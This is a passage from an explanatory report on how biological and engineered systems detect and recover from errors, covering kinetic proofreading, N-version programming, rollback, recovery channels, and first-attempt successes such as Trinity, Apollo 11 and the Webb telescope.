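### Paying for a second check

Cells also need accuracy when they build proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Right and wrong amino acids can fit the cell's machinery almost equally well. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that a cell that relied on the fit alone would get more than 5 per cent of amino acids wrong. At that rate, a chain of 300 would be perfect about once in five million attempts. For half the chains to be perfect, the error rate must be below about 0.2 per cent.

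Suppose an enzyme can bind either the right molecule or a similar wrong one, and the wrong one falls off more readily. The smallest fraction of errors it can achieve with one such test is

*f* = e^(−Δ*G*/*RT*)

where Δ*G* is the difference in binding energy, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature.

Adding more tests does not by itself reduce errors. If the molecules settle into equilibrium, they can enter a later stage through its exit, without passing the earlier test. The error fraction then stays at *f* no matter how many stages there are.

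The solution that Hopfield (1974), in *Kinetic Proofreading*, and Ninio (1975) proposed independently is to spend energy between two tests:

1. The enzyme binds a molecule. Most wrong ones fall off, and a fraction *f* get through.
2. The enzyme breaks down ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most work in cells. This drives the bound molecule into a new state, and the step almost never runs backwards.
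3. The molecule can now fall off again by a different exit, and most of the remaining wrong ones do.

The second test applies to a group that is already mostly right, because molecules can rarely reach the new state without passing the first test. If the second test is as strict as the first, the error fraction falls from *f* to *f* × *f*. For example, two tests that each let through 1 wrong molecule in 100 together let through 1 in 10,000.

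Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976) tested kinetic proofreading in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*. They studied an enzyme that attaches the amino acid isoleucine to its carrier but sometimes accepts valine, which is slightly smaller. If the enzyme had no second chance to reject an amino acid, it would use one ATP molecule for each one it attached. It used 1.5 for each isoleucine and 270 for each valine, so it was rejecting 269 of every 270 valines that had passed the first test.

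The second test also rejected a third of the isoleucines, so it improved accuracy by a factor of 180 rather than 270. The first test favoured isoleucine by a factor of about 100, so the two tests together give an error rate of about 1 in 18,000. Hopfield and colleagues round this to 1 in 10,000.

If the two amino acids are equally common, the same figures imply that for every isoleucine the enzyme attaches, it uses 1.5 ATP molecules on isoleucine and only about 0.015 on valine. Without the second test, it would use about 1 in total. Proofreading therefore uses roughly half an ATP molecule per correct attachment, nearly all of it on isoleucine that the enzyme wrongly rejects.

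It also takes extra time, since each rejected isoleucine has to start again. But going slower does not always improve accuracy. *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition*, which simulated a similar process in immune cells, found that errors increased sharply at very slow speeds if molecules could skip the early steps. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy conflict only near the limits of what a system can do. A network far from those limits could improve one without worsening the others.

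### Stopping the cell, or destroying it

Some damage takes longer to repair than the cell's normal schedule allows. Cells therefore have checkpoints, stages at which they stop unless certain conditions hold. A cell with damaged DNA can pause before copying it and again before dividing, which gives repair enzymes time to work. During division, the cell also waits until every chromosome has attached to the fibres that will pull the copies apart.

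If repair fails, an animal cell can destroy itself. A protein called p53 helps stop damaged cells from dividing and can trigger programmed cell death, in which the cell's own enzymes take it apart and other cells absorb the remains. Badly sunburnt skin loses many cells this way. The body can tolerate the loss because other skin cells divide to replace the dead ones. Programmed cell death is much less useful in the brain, which cannot replace most of its nerve cells.

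Cancer can develop when the mechanisms that deal with damage are themselves damaged. About half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene for p53. People who inherit a faulty copy of a mismatch repair gene are much more likely to get bowel cancer, often at an early age.

A cell without mismatch repair acquires other mutations faster, including in the genes that control its checkpoints. If a cancer needs two more specific mutations and each becomes 100 times as likely, the chance of getting both within a short period rises about 10,000-fold. A cell with faulty checkpoints can also divide faster than its healthy neighbours, so faulty cells become more common.

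### Unlike parts that do the same job

A spare that differs from the original part is less likely to share its faults. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) call the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job "degeneracy", and argue that it occurs throughout biology, from genes to populations. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats to show how degeneracy differs from redundancy. A boat with two engines has redundancy, but dirty fuel could stop both. Few things would disable both the sails and the oars on a boat that has degeneracy.

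Geneticists look for such backups by disabling a gene and seeing how well the organism copes. Yeast can still grow in the laboratory after losing any single one of about four-fifths of its genes. This is weaker evidence of degeneracy than it seems, because some of those genes have near-identical duplicates, which is ordinary redundancy, and others may matter only in conditions the laboratory did not reproduce, such as heat or starvation.

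The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is a better example. It has a proofreading enzyme like the one in *E. coli*, but according to *The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis*, it copies its DNA just as accurately when researchers remove that enzyme. A different enzyme appears to help with proofreading. *M. smegmatis*, a related bacterium, has no mismatch repair, so greater accuracy at other stages must make up for this.

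Nobody knows how much of the robustness of living things comes from degeneracy. It may also have a drawback, since *Degeneracy* reports that increasing degeneracy in models of neural networks always increased complexity. That measure of complexity came from information theory and differs from Perrow's, but engineers who use unlike backups face a similar problem. They have to design, test and maintain two mechanisms and check how each affects the rest of the system.

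### Robust to some things and fragile to others

Organisms can tolerate large changes in temperature or diet but die from a small amount of toxin. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that we should expect this combination in any system that design or natural selection has tuned to perform well despite particular hazards.

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the argument with a model forest on a square grid. A spark lands on one square, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks usually land and wants as many trees as possible to survive. The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. They found that such layouts could save more than 90 per cent of the forest, far more than random planting could. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and a change in where sparks land can be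 disastrous.

An invented forest of 100 hectares shows the size of the effect. Nine in ten sparks land in the northern 10 hectares, so the forester divides the north into ten patches of 1 hectare and the south into three patches of 30. The average fire burns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 hectares

Thirteen equal patches would lose 7.7 hectares. If the climate then changes and sparks land evenly across the forest, the average fire in the tuned forest burns

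0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.1 hectares

The equal patches still lose only 7.7.

The evidence that living things work like this is mostly indirect. Carlson and Doyle point out that changing a single gene can be catastrophic for an organism, but they say their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) analysed three mathematical models of the cell cycle and found that the fragile mechanisms included targets of drugs in cancer trials. This fits the theory, but drug developers look for targets whose disruption will stop cells dividing, so some overlap would be likely anyway.

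Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, criticised the theory for assuming that the designer cares only about the average harvest. A forester to whom losing twice as much is more than twice as bad would make the biggest patches smaller. In their simulations, a strongly cautious design made very large fires much rarer and reduced the average yield only from 90.4 to 88.8 per cent. They also noted that the sizes of real forest fires don't follow the pattern the theory predicts.

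If they are right, extreme fragility results partly from what the designer chose to maximise, and a system can avoid much of it by giving up a little performance. Newman and colleagues expected cautious designs to cope better with faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks too, but did not test this, and caution may reduce performance more in other systems. They were unsure which kind of design evolution produces. Natural selection might maximise average performance regardless of risk, or it might favour cautious designs over long periods because the others eventually suffer a disaster.

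### Populations and extinction

A population can survive errors that kill its members. *E. coli* acquires about one new mutation per 1,000 cell divisions, so a billion cells produce about a million mutants each generation. Some of these mutations kill the cell, but the rest of the population survives. Occasionally one helps, for example by making the cell resistant to an antibiotic.

This is trial and error in which no one investigates the errors. Airlines can learn from one another's crashes, but a bacterium that dies from a mutation passes nothing on, so the same fatal mutations keep occurring. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million positions, each of which can change to any of three other bases, making about 14 million possible changes. If all were equally likely, each would recur about once every 14 generations in a population of a billion cells.

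Trial and error also stops if every individual dies, because selection has nothing left to work on. Yeast cells that lack both proofreading and mismatch repair can make so many errors copying their DNA that the whole line dies out. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* studied mutants that survived because of a further mutation, which their descendants inherited. Even a large population can die out if every member is vulnerable to the same threat, such as a disease.

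Biology also looks like a better guide for engineers than it is, because most species that ever lived are extinct and we study repair mechanisms mainly in the descendants of the survivors. Judging rocket companies only by those that reached a fifth launch would introduce the same bias. Evolution is also only partial evidence for Gall's rule that working complex systems grow from working simple ones. Every ancestor of a living organism had to survive long enough to reproduce, which fits the rule, but evolution cannot design an organism from scratch, so its record doesn't show whether engineers who design that way will fail.

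Individual repair mechanisms transfer from living things to machines better than the overall method does. Successive checks, pauses for repair and dissimilar backups can all help a machine, if engineers account for the conditions that make them work in cells. Mismatch repair, for example, needs a current marker of which DNA strand is newer. Checks in machines also depend on current information, and the AWS outage of 2025 began with a check that had gone out of date. Kinetic proofreading can reject a third of the correct molecules because each rejection uses only one ATP molecule and causes a short delay. A rocket's safety system has to be much more selective because a mistaken rejection can destroy the rocket, as happened when an overcautious system ended the flight of Japan's KAIROS.

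Trial and error on evolution's scale requires that each trial use few resources and that the builders survive their failures. Engineers can come close to this in simulations and on test stands, where, unlike evolution, they can also find out why each attempt failed.

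## How do engineered systems recover from errors?

Recovery usually takes four steps: detecting an error, containing it before it spreads, restoring correct service, and correcting the fault that caused the error. A machine can often do the first three by itself, but the fourth usually requires people who have some way to reach the machine. The standard methods work much better against parts that break at random than against design mistakes, which every copy of a design shares.

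### Detecting errors by voting

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. He showed how quickly small errors add up. If a memory cell rewrites its single bit every cycle and gets it wrong once in 1,000 cycles on average, then after 1,000 cycles the bit has only a 57 per cent chance of being right, little better than a coin toss.

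One of his remedies was to run three copies of a machine and accept the majority answer. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability *p*, and the copies fail independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 0.001, this comes to about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single copy.

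Now suppose a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once. That cause alone makes the majority wrong 100 times in a million, and independent failures add only two or three more. Voting then makes the machine ten times as reliable, instead of more than 300 times. Adding a fourth or fifth copy hardly helps, because the shared cause would make those copies fail too.

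Majority voting among redundant copies makes a system less reliable than a single copy if each copy is wrong more than half the time. This can happen to hardware that nobody can service. If each of three computers has a 60 per cent chance of breaking down before the end of a long space mission, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least two will.

The part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine of this kind can't be more reliable than its last part. If the vote counter errs once in 1,000 times, like the copies, the final answer is wrong 1,003 times in a million, which is slightly worse than using one copy and no vote.

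He avoided this by sending each signal along a bundle of wires, so that the output doesn't depend on a single last part. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. At each stage, extra parts combine signals from randomly mixed wires to push the bundle back towards all on or all off. If each part errs once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 does so only about three times in ten billion.

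Making a computer reliable through redundancy takes a lot of hardware. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 copies of every component to run for eight hours between errors, which he called impractical with the technology of the time. He assumed that each part fails at a constant rate regardless of its history, which he conceded was unrealistic.

### Programs that fail together

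Like other kinds of redundancy, voting doesn't protect against a bug that every copy shares. N-version programming is meant to avoid shared bugs by having separate teams write programs from the same specification, then voting on the programs' outputs. It helps to the extent that the teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the 27-version experiment that Butler and Finelli cited. Students at two universities wrote the versions, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million inputs and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

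The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. The common faults involved versions from both universities, so they can't have come from students copying their neighbours.

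Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. The most prominent was Algirdas Avižienis, who later helped write the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. He and his former students argued that the programmers had used a casual process on a small problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in their critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They found no sign that the study cited against them had tested whether programs failed independently. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving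 reliability*, which they said had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence, but their results still show that voting helps, and they never claimed otherwise. A single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while three versions voting together failed about 4 times in 100,000, an improvement of about 18 times. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million.

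Later experiments also found moderate gains from voting among three versions of a program. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that voting reduced failures by a factor of about 4 in the NASA study and 13 in a flight-control experiment. The NASA figure is uncertain because the failure rates that Knight and Leveson quote for the same study imply a factor of about 30.

Bishop also explains why the missile problem may have been an unusually hard test for N-version programming. Its specification combined many conditions with "or". If an alarm should sound when any of 15 conditions is true, a mistake in one condition has no effect as long as another is true. The mistake matters only when all the others are false, and that happens on the same inputs for every version. Different mistakes in different programs therefore tend to cause failures on the same inputs.

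Separate teams also copy faults from the specification they share. In one experiment with reactor protection software, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these included 10 of the 18 that acceptance testing missed.

In principle, diverse programs could fail together even less often than independent ones, if one team struggles with inputs that another finds easy. Bishop describes pairs of faults that never caused a failure together, because one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. But nobody knows how to produce such pairs on purpose.

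Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with many versions again. The lower price doesn't make the versions' mistakes more independent, and programs written by the same model may well share more mistakes than programs written by different people.

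### Containing the error

A system with only two versions can detect when they disagree but not which one is right. A cell comparing two strands of DNA has the same limitation. Detecting a disagreement is still useful if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. If their results differed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that moved the wing slats and flaps, and the crew could land without it.

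Suppose each program fails once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. Two programs fail together only once in a million runs, while a majority vote among three programs fails about three times in a million. However, the two-program system stops whenever either program fails alone, which happens about once in 500 runs. This suits a train, which can wait at a red light, but not a rocket in flight.

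Spacecraft have a similar way of stopping, called safe mode. When the onboard computer detects a problem it can't handle, it switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, and waits for instructions over a simple radio link. This gives engineers on Earth days or weeks to work out what happened. Safe mode doesn't repair the fault, and it fails if the fault is in the radio, the power supply or the system that controls where the spacecraft points. It also doesn't help when waiting would be fatal. A spacecraft that stops firing its engine halfway through entering orbit may fly past the planet, and the Mars Polar Lander could not have paused on its way down.

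### Restoring service

Computer programs usually recover from a crash by rolling back to their last checkpoint and continuing from there. A checkpoint is a copy of the program's state, saved on storage that a crash won't erase.

Suppose a calculation needs 100 hours and the computer crashes at random about once every 20 hours. If the calculation must restart from the beginning after each crash, it will take nearly 3,000 hours on average. If it saves a checkpoint after every hour of work, and each checkpoint takes three minutes to save, it will take about 108 hours. Simon's watchmaker Hora benefited from finished units in the same way.

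Rolling back is harder when several programs exchange messages. Suppose one program tells another that a payment has arrived, then crashes and rolls back to a moment before it sent the message. The second program has recorded a payment that the first has no record of reporting, so it has to roll back too, which may force a third to do the same. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) calls this the domino effect. If every program saves checkpoints on its own schedule, the whole system may have to go back to the beginning. Programs can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints, or by logging messages so that they can replay what happened after the last checkpoint.

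Rollback can't undo effects outside the computer. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printed character and cash dispensed by an ATM. A system can at best delay each such action until it has saved enough information to recover the state that led to it. Similarly, an AI company that withdraws a model and brings back an older one can't undo what the withdrawn model has already done.

Most of these methods also assume that a faulty program stops. If it keeps running with a wrong number in memory and saves a checkpoint, rollback will restore the wrong number. If the crash came from a design fault, repeating the same work on the same inputs will cause another crash. Ariane 5's navigation software would have failed again if it had restarted with the same readings.

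In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley argued that engineers had concentrated too much on preventing failures and too little on repairing them quickly. *Recovery Oriented Computing*, a 2002 report by David Patterson and colleagues, treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with. The argument rests on the standard formula for availability, the share of time that a system is working:

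availability = *F* / (*F* + *R*)

where *F* is the average time to a failure and *R* is the average time to recover from one. A service that runs for 1,000 hours and then takes 10 hours to repair is available 99 per cent of the time. Halving the repair time improves availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures.

Fox's *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* gives several reasons to work on repair time. Repair time is easier to measure than time between failures, because checking a manufacturer's claim that its disks last 120 years takes many years of running them, while repairs take hours or days. Short failures may also do less damage. The auction site eBay was down for 280 minutes in April 2002. A six-minute outage every week would have meant roughly the same availability over a year, but each outage would have affected far fewer customers.

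One simple technique is to restart only the faulty part of a system instead of all of it, which cut recovery time at an amateur satellite ground station by a factor of three to four. The researchers were also adding an undo function to a mail server, because more than half of all outages in surveys of telephone networks and internet services were attributed to operators.

Availability is a poor measure where a brief failure can be fatal. A flight-control computer that stops for one second a day is available 99.999 per cent of the time, but the aircraft might not survive that second. Quick repair is most valuable for services like eBay, where customers can come back later.

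### Correcting the cause

A restarted service still contains the fault that brought it down. Finding that fault in a large system can take longer than restarting the system, so the Stanford and Berkeley researchers built a tool called Pinpoint to narrow the search. It tracks customer requests through the system, then looks for parts that failed requests used more often than successful ones.

Engineers can also insert errors on purpose to look for faults before they cause trouble. *Recovery Oriented Computing (ROC)* recommends doing this systematically to test emergency systems. Recovery software especially needs such tests because it seldom runs, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the software is needed. Fox describes a tool that sits between a program and the standard library of functions it relies on. The tool makes some of the program's requests fail, as they might on a computer short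 of memory, and engineers watch how the program responds.

This kind of test, called fault injection, doesn't repair anything, and it covers only the failures that somebody thinks to inject. It may also be too mild to reveal much. Cutting off a database for a minute on a quiet night would probably not have exposed the problem that delayed AWS's recovery in October 2025, when thousands of leases expired during an outage of more than two hours. A longer test might have exposed it, but in a live service it might also have caused the same kind of outage.

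### Keeping a way in

Once people know how to correct a fault, they still need a recovery channel, which is a way to get the correction to the machine. This channel is easy to take for granted when the machine is nearby.

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant spacecraft from Earth. In November 2023 it began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the problem to a failed memory chip in the computer that prepares data for transmission. They couldn't replace the chip, so they divided the code it had held into pieces, stored them elsewhere in the computer's memory, and updated the references between them. In April 2024 the spacecraft began sending readable reports on its condition again. The repair was possible because Voyager 1 could still receive commands and transmit.

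In 1982, an update to the Viking 1 lander overwrote its antenna-pointing software, cutting off the link engineers needed to repair it. According to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, they had sent the update to manage how far the lander's worn battery discharged. The missing software still existed on Earth, so the lander might have been easy to repair if anyone could have reached it. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

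Computers on Earth can lose their recovery channels too. CrowdStrike's security software starts while Windows is still loading so that it can catch attacks that begin then. In July 2024, an update to the software included a faulty file that made Windows crash. When an affected computer restarted, it usually loaded the file and crashed again before it could download the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within hours, but this did little for computers that had already received it. Technicians had to start many of them by hand in a reduced mode that did not load CrowdStrike's software, then delete the file. If a computer's disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and an organisation that kept its keys on a crashed server had to restore that server first.

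The faults in Viking 1 and in the Windows computers arrived through the same channel meant to deliver repairs. This suggests that a system's recovery channel should not depend on anything a repair might break. A lander could keep an old copy of its software in memory that updates can't change, and return to it if it hears nothing from Earth for a week. A software company can send an update to a few hundred computers and wait to see whether they restart. The reduced mode in Windows partly followed this rule, since it worked without CrowdStrike's software, but it needed someone at the keyboard.

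A separate channel can fail too. If a main channel and a backup each fail once in 100 times, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut, both will fail together about once in 1,000. A backup also adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system, a risk Perrow warned about with safety devices. For example, the timer that returns a lander to its old software might go off by mistake in the middle of an important manoeuvre.

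*Irretrievability* argues that being able to send updates to a distant spacecraft does not make it as easy to fix as a car that a mechanic can walk over to. This is true of faults that disable the communication link and of broken hardware that software can't work around. But the paper understates how well updates can deal with other faults, since Voyager 1 was still working more than 46 years after launch.

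Sending updates over the channel also carries a risk. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of cutting off contact with a spacecraft, the chance of losing contact over 50 updates is about 40 per cent. Engineers may therefore do better to leave a minor fault uncorrected.

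## Why did some complex systems work the first time?

The first nuclear explosion, the first Moon landing and the James Webb Space Telescope all succeeded on the first attempt, largely because their builders had tested almost everything except the final run. Earlier tests exposed many of the faults that could have ruined these attempts, and the builders had built in enough margin to tolerate some of the others. Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, had an expert team and a working theory, but it exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because the theory was wrong about one ingredient.

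### Trinity

On 16 July 1945, Los Alamos scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Conventional explosives had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, a process called implosion.

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reports that the laboratory performed hundreds of implosion experiments in the months beforehand. It had already abandoned a simpler design, which fired one piece of plutonium at another, because measurements in 1944 showed that it would go off before the pieces had fully come together. The laboratory found this flaw through calculations and laboratory measurements, so the design never became a failed first attempt.

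The organisers also rehearsed the test itself. *Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976), an official account by the physicist who directed the test, describes the preparations. On 7 May the team blew up 100 tons of TNT to try out the instruments. Only 2 of 47 flash bombs went off, because there were not enough batteries, and two cameras took no pictures because nobody pressed the buttons. The team responded by laying about 20 miles of road, finding more vehicles and recommending a cutoff date for adding equipment. In early July, a crew drove an inert copy of the device to the site and practised assembling it. They also drove a copy containing some real explosive charges over rough ground for eight hours, then took it apart to look for damage.

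Two days before the Trinity test, the physicist Edward Creutz imploded a full-size copy of the bomb without its plutonium. The first results suggested that the bomb's implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, rechecked the data within hours and concluded that Trinity would most likely work. A practice run of the unit that fired the explosives also failed that day, and the Nuclear Museum attributes that failure to worn-out practice equipment. Both false alarms could have delayed the test if nobody had been able to tell whether the problem was in the device or in the rehearsal.

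All this gave the scientists some confidence that the device would explode, but little idea how powerfully. Bainbridge planned for a yield of between 100 and 10,000 tons of TNT, most likely 4,000. The official estimate of the actual yield is 21,000 tons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) raised it to 24,800, give or take 2,000. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) estimated only 9,100 tons, but that figure is very uncertain and fits the energy from the plutonium core alone better than it fits the total.

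The scientists' bets varied just as widely. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* reports that Edward Teller picked about 45,000 tons, while Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reputedly picked 200. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he chose only because the low numbers were taken. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he bet on about 1,000 tons because he had no confidence in the physicists' calculations.

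Trinity succeeded even though its yield forecast was wrong by a factor of five, because the scientists needed a large explosion, not one of a particular size. Bainbridge had also arranged to protect people and structures from an explosion of up to 200,000 tons of TNT, nearly ten times the actual yield. The arrangements for fallout were weaker. Carr describes the safety plan as flexible and reasonably thorough but "in hindsight, somewhat lacking".

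In this report's terms, Trinity was a first attempt but not a critical one, because a failure would not have ended the project. The laboratory had planned to explode the device inside a 214-ton steel vessel so that it could recover the plutonium if the test failed. It dropped this plan in March 1945, partly because the vessel would have spoiled the measurements and partly because plutonium production was rising.

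The Trinity test could have disappointed. A week later, Oppenheimer estimated that the first plutonium bomb used in combat had about a 12 per cent chance of performing below its best and about a 2 per cent chance of yielding less than the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT. That bomb had almost the same design as the Trinity device, so the test presumably ran similar risks.

The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the Trinity test worked without a full-scale test of its own. It fired one piece of uranium at another, which was much simpler than the plutonium bomb's implosion design, and Carr reports that the laboratory had rigorously tested every component. The same scientists insisted on a full test of the plutonium bomb because, as Bainbridge explains, they thought the step from experiments and theory to a practical bomb was enormous. They were willing to skip the full test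 only when they could predict nearly everything about how a bomb would work from tests of its parts.

These bombs may be unusual in having worked the first time. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a major technology is almost always of little practical use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took a day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks. He calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception, and suggests that secrecy, haste and scarce materials forced its designers to solve practical problems before they built anything that exploded. He stresses that he has not rigorously checked whether the pattern holds.

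### Apollo 11

By the time Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, on 20 July 1969, NASA had already flown most of the journey:

- Apollo 8, in December 1968, took a crew to the Moon and orbited it ten times, without a lander.
- Apollo 9, in March 1969, tested the lander with a crew in Earth orbit, where it separated from the main spacecraft and docked with it again.
- Apollo 10, in May 1969, took the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back.

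Apollo 11 was the first crewed mission to attempt the final descent, the landing, the work on the surface and the take-off from the Moon. Earlier missions had already carried out most of the other steps that could have killed the crew.

The programme had failed badly before this. A fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts in 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft. On the second test flight of the Saturn V rocket, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Nobody was on board, and engineers dealt with the causes before the next Saturn V flight, which carried a crew.

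Several things still went wrong during the landing. A radar that the crew did not need for the descent sent the onboard computer a stream of useless signals, which left it too little time to finish its work. It raised an alarm and restarted several times, but its programmers had designed it to keep the most important tasks, such as steering, and drop the others. Earlier that month, controllers on the ground had wrongly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm. Afterwards they had written down which alarms were serious, so they knew that the real landing could continue.

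The lander was also heading beyond its target, towards a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong took over the steering and flew past the crater. This used extra fuel, and he landed with less than a minute's supply left. For most of the descent, the crew could also have abandoned the landing and returned to orbit in the lander's upper stage, which had its own engine and fuel.

The rehearsals did not guarantee success. Armstrong later said he had expected a 90 per cent chance of getting home but only an even chance of landing on that attempt. If he was right, Apollo 11 was somewhat lucky to land, although it was well prepared to survive a failure.

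### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA and its partners launched the Webb telescope in December 2021. It had to unfold itself on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, items with no backup whose failure could ruin the mission. Most of them were involved in unfolding the telescope, including its five-layer sunshield, which is about the size of a tennis court.

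If each item had worked 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of all 344 working would have been

0.999^344 ≈ 0.71

For a 99 per cent chance of success, each item could fail only about once in 34,000 attempts. The engineers could not unfold the telescope enough times to verify that rate, so they had to look for particular defects and remove them.

Engineers found serious faults in the James Webb Space Telescope before launch. The sunshield tore during practice unfolding in 2017. Screws and washers came loose in 2018 after a test that exposed part of the spacecraft to noise as loud as a launch. Technicians had also damaged thruster valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. Repairs and further tests helped delay the launch from 2018 to 2021, but the mission might well have failed if it had kept to its original schedule.

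The tests could not reproduce everything. Engineers kept the mirror and instruments in a giant vacuum chamber at very low temperatures for about three months, but no chamber could hold the complete telescope with its sunshield open. They also had to practise the unfolding under gravity, with equipment to support the weight.

During the real unfolding, controllers could not have replaced a broken part, but they could stop between most of the steps, which gave them time to avoid breaking one. When switches did not indicate that the sunshield's cover had rolled back, the controllers checked temperature and motion readings before continuing. They later spent extra time adjusting the power supply and cooling some motors before tightening the sunshield.

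### Castle Bravo

In 1952, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb device that used liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and needed elaborate cooling equipment. Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, which combined deuterium with lithium.

About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers expected to take part in the reaction. The rest was lithium-7, which they assumed was inert. But fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, which produced more fuel. The designers had predicted about 6 megatons, and the bomb released 15.

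Radioactive fallout gave people on the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik radiation sickness, and the authorities did not evacuate them until days later. The fallout also poisoned the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died six months later.

The designers could not have learned about the problem with lithium-7 from the 1952 success, because the earlier device did not use lithium as its fuel. The Ariane 5's engineers made a similar mistake when they trusted software that had worked on the Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory. Physicists could probably have discovered the lithium-7 problem in a laboratory by bombarding the material with fast neutrons, but they had little reason to check because they were confident it was inert.

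Castle Bravo's yield forecast was more accurate than Trinity's, off by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. The error did more harm because the bomb was about 700 times as powerful as Trinity and its fallout reached inhabited islands. Lithium-7 was not the only gap in the theory. Five weeks later, designers at another laboratory expected a device called Koon to yield about 1 megaton, with a range of 0.33 to 3.5, but it yielded only 0.11.

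### A ball, a ramp and a cup

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes a workshop exercise that illustrates the choice between calculating and measuring. The organiser rolls a metal ball down a toy car track and off a table, and participants have to place a cup on the floor where the ball will land. They can measure anything and try parts of the run, but they get only one complete run. The exercise is meant as an analogy for building advanced AI.

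If the ball leaves the track horizontally at speed *v*, from a height *h* above the floor, it lands at a distance of

*d* = *v* × √(2*h*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This part of the problem is easy, and the difficulty is finding *v*.

A typical participant calculates the ball's speed, *v*, from the height *H* that it descends on the track. If all the energy goes into forward motion, *v* is √(2*gH*). In johnswentworth and Lorell's example, this gives 3.4 metres a second, and the ball should land 0.8 metres away. But a solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two-sevenths of its energy into spinning, which lowers the speed to about 2.9 metres a second and the distance to about 0.68 metres. The track also bends and absorbs some energy, which the textbook formula leaves out.

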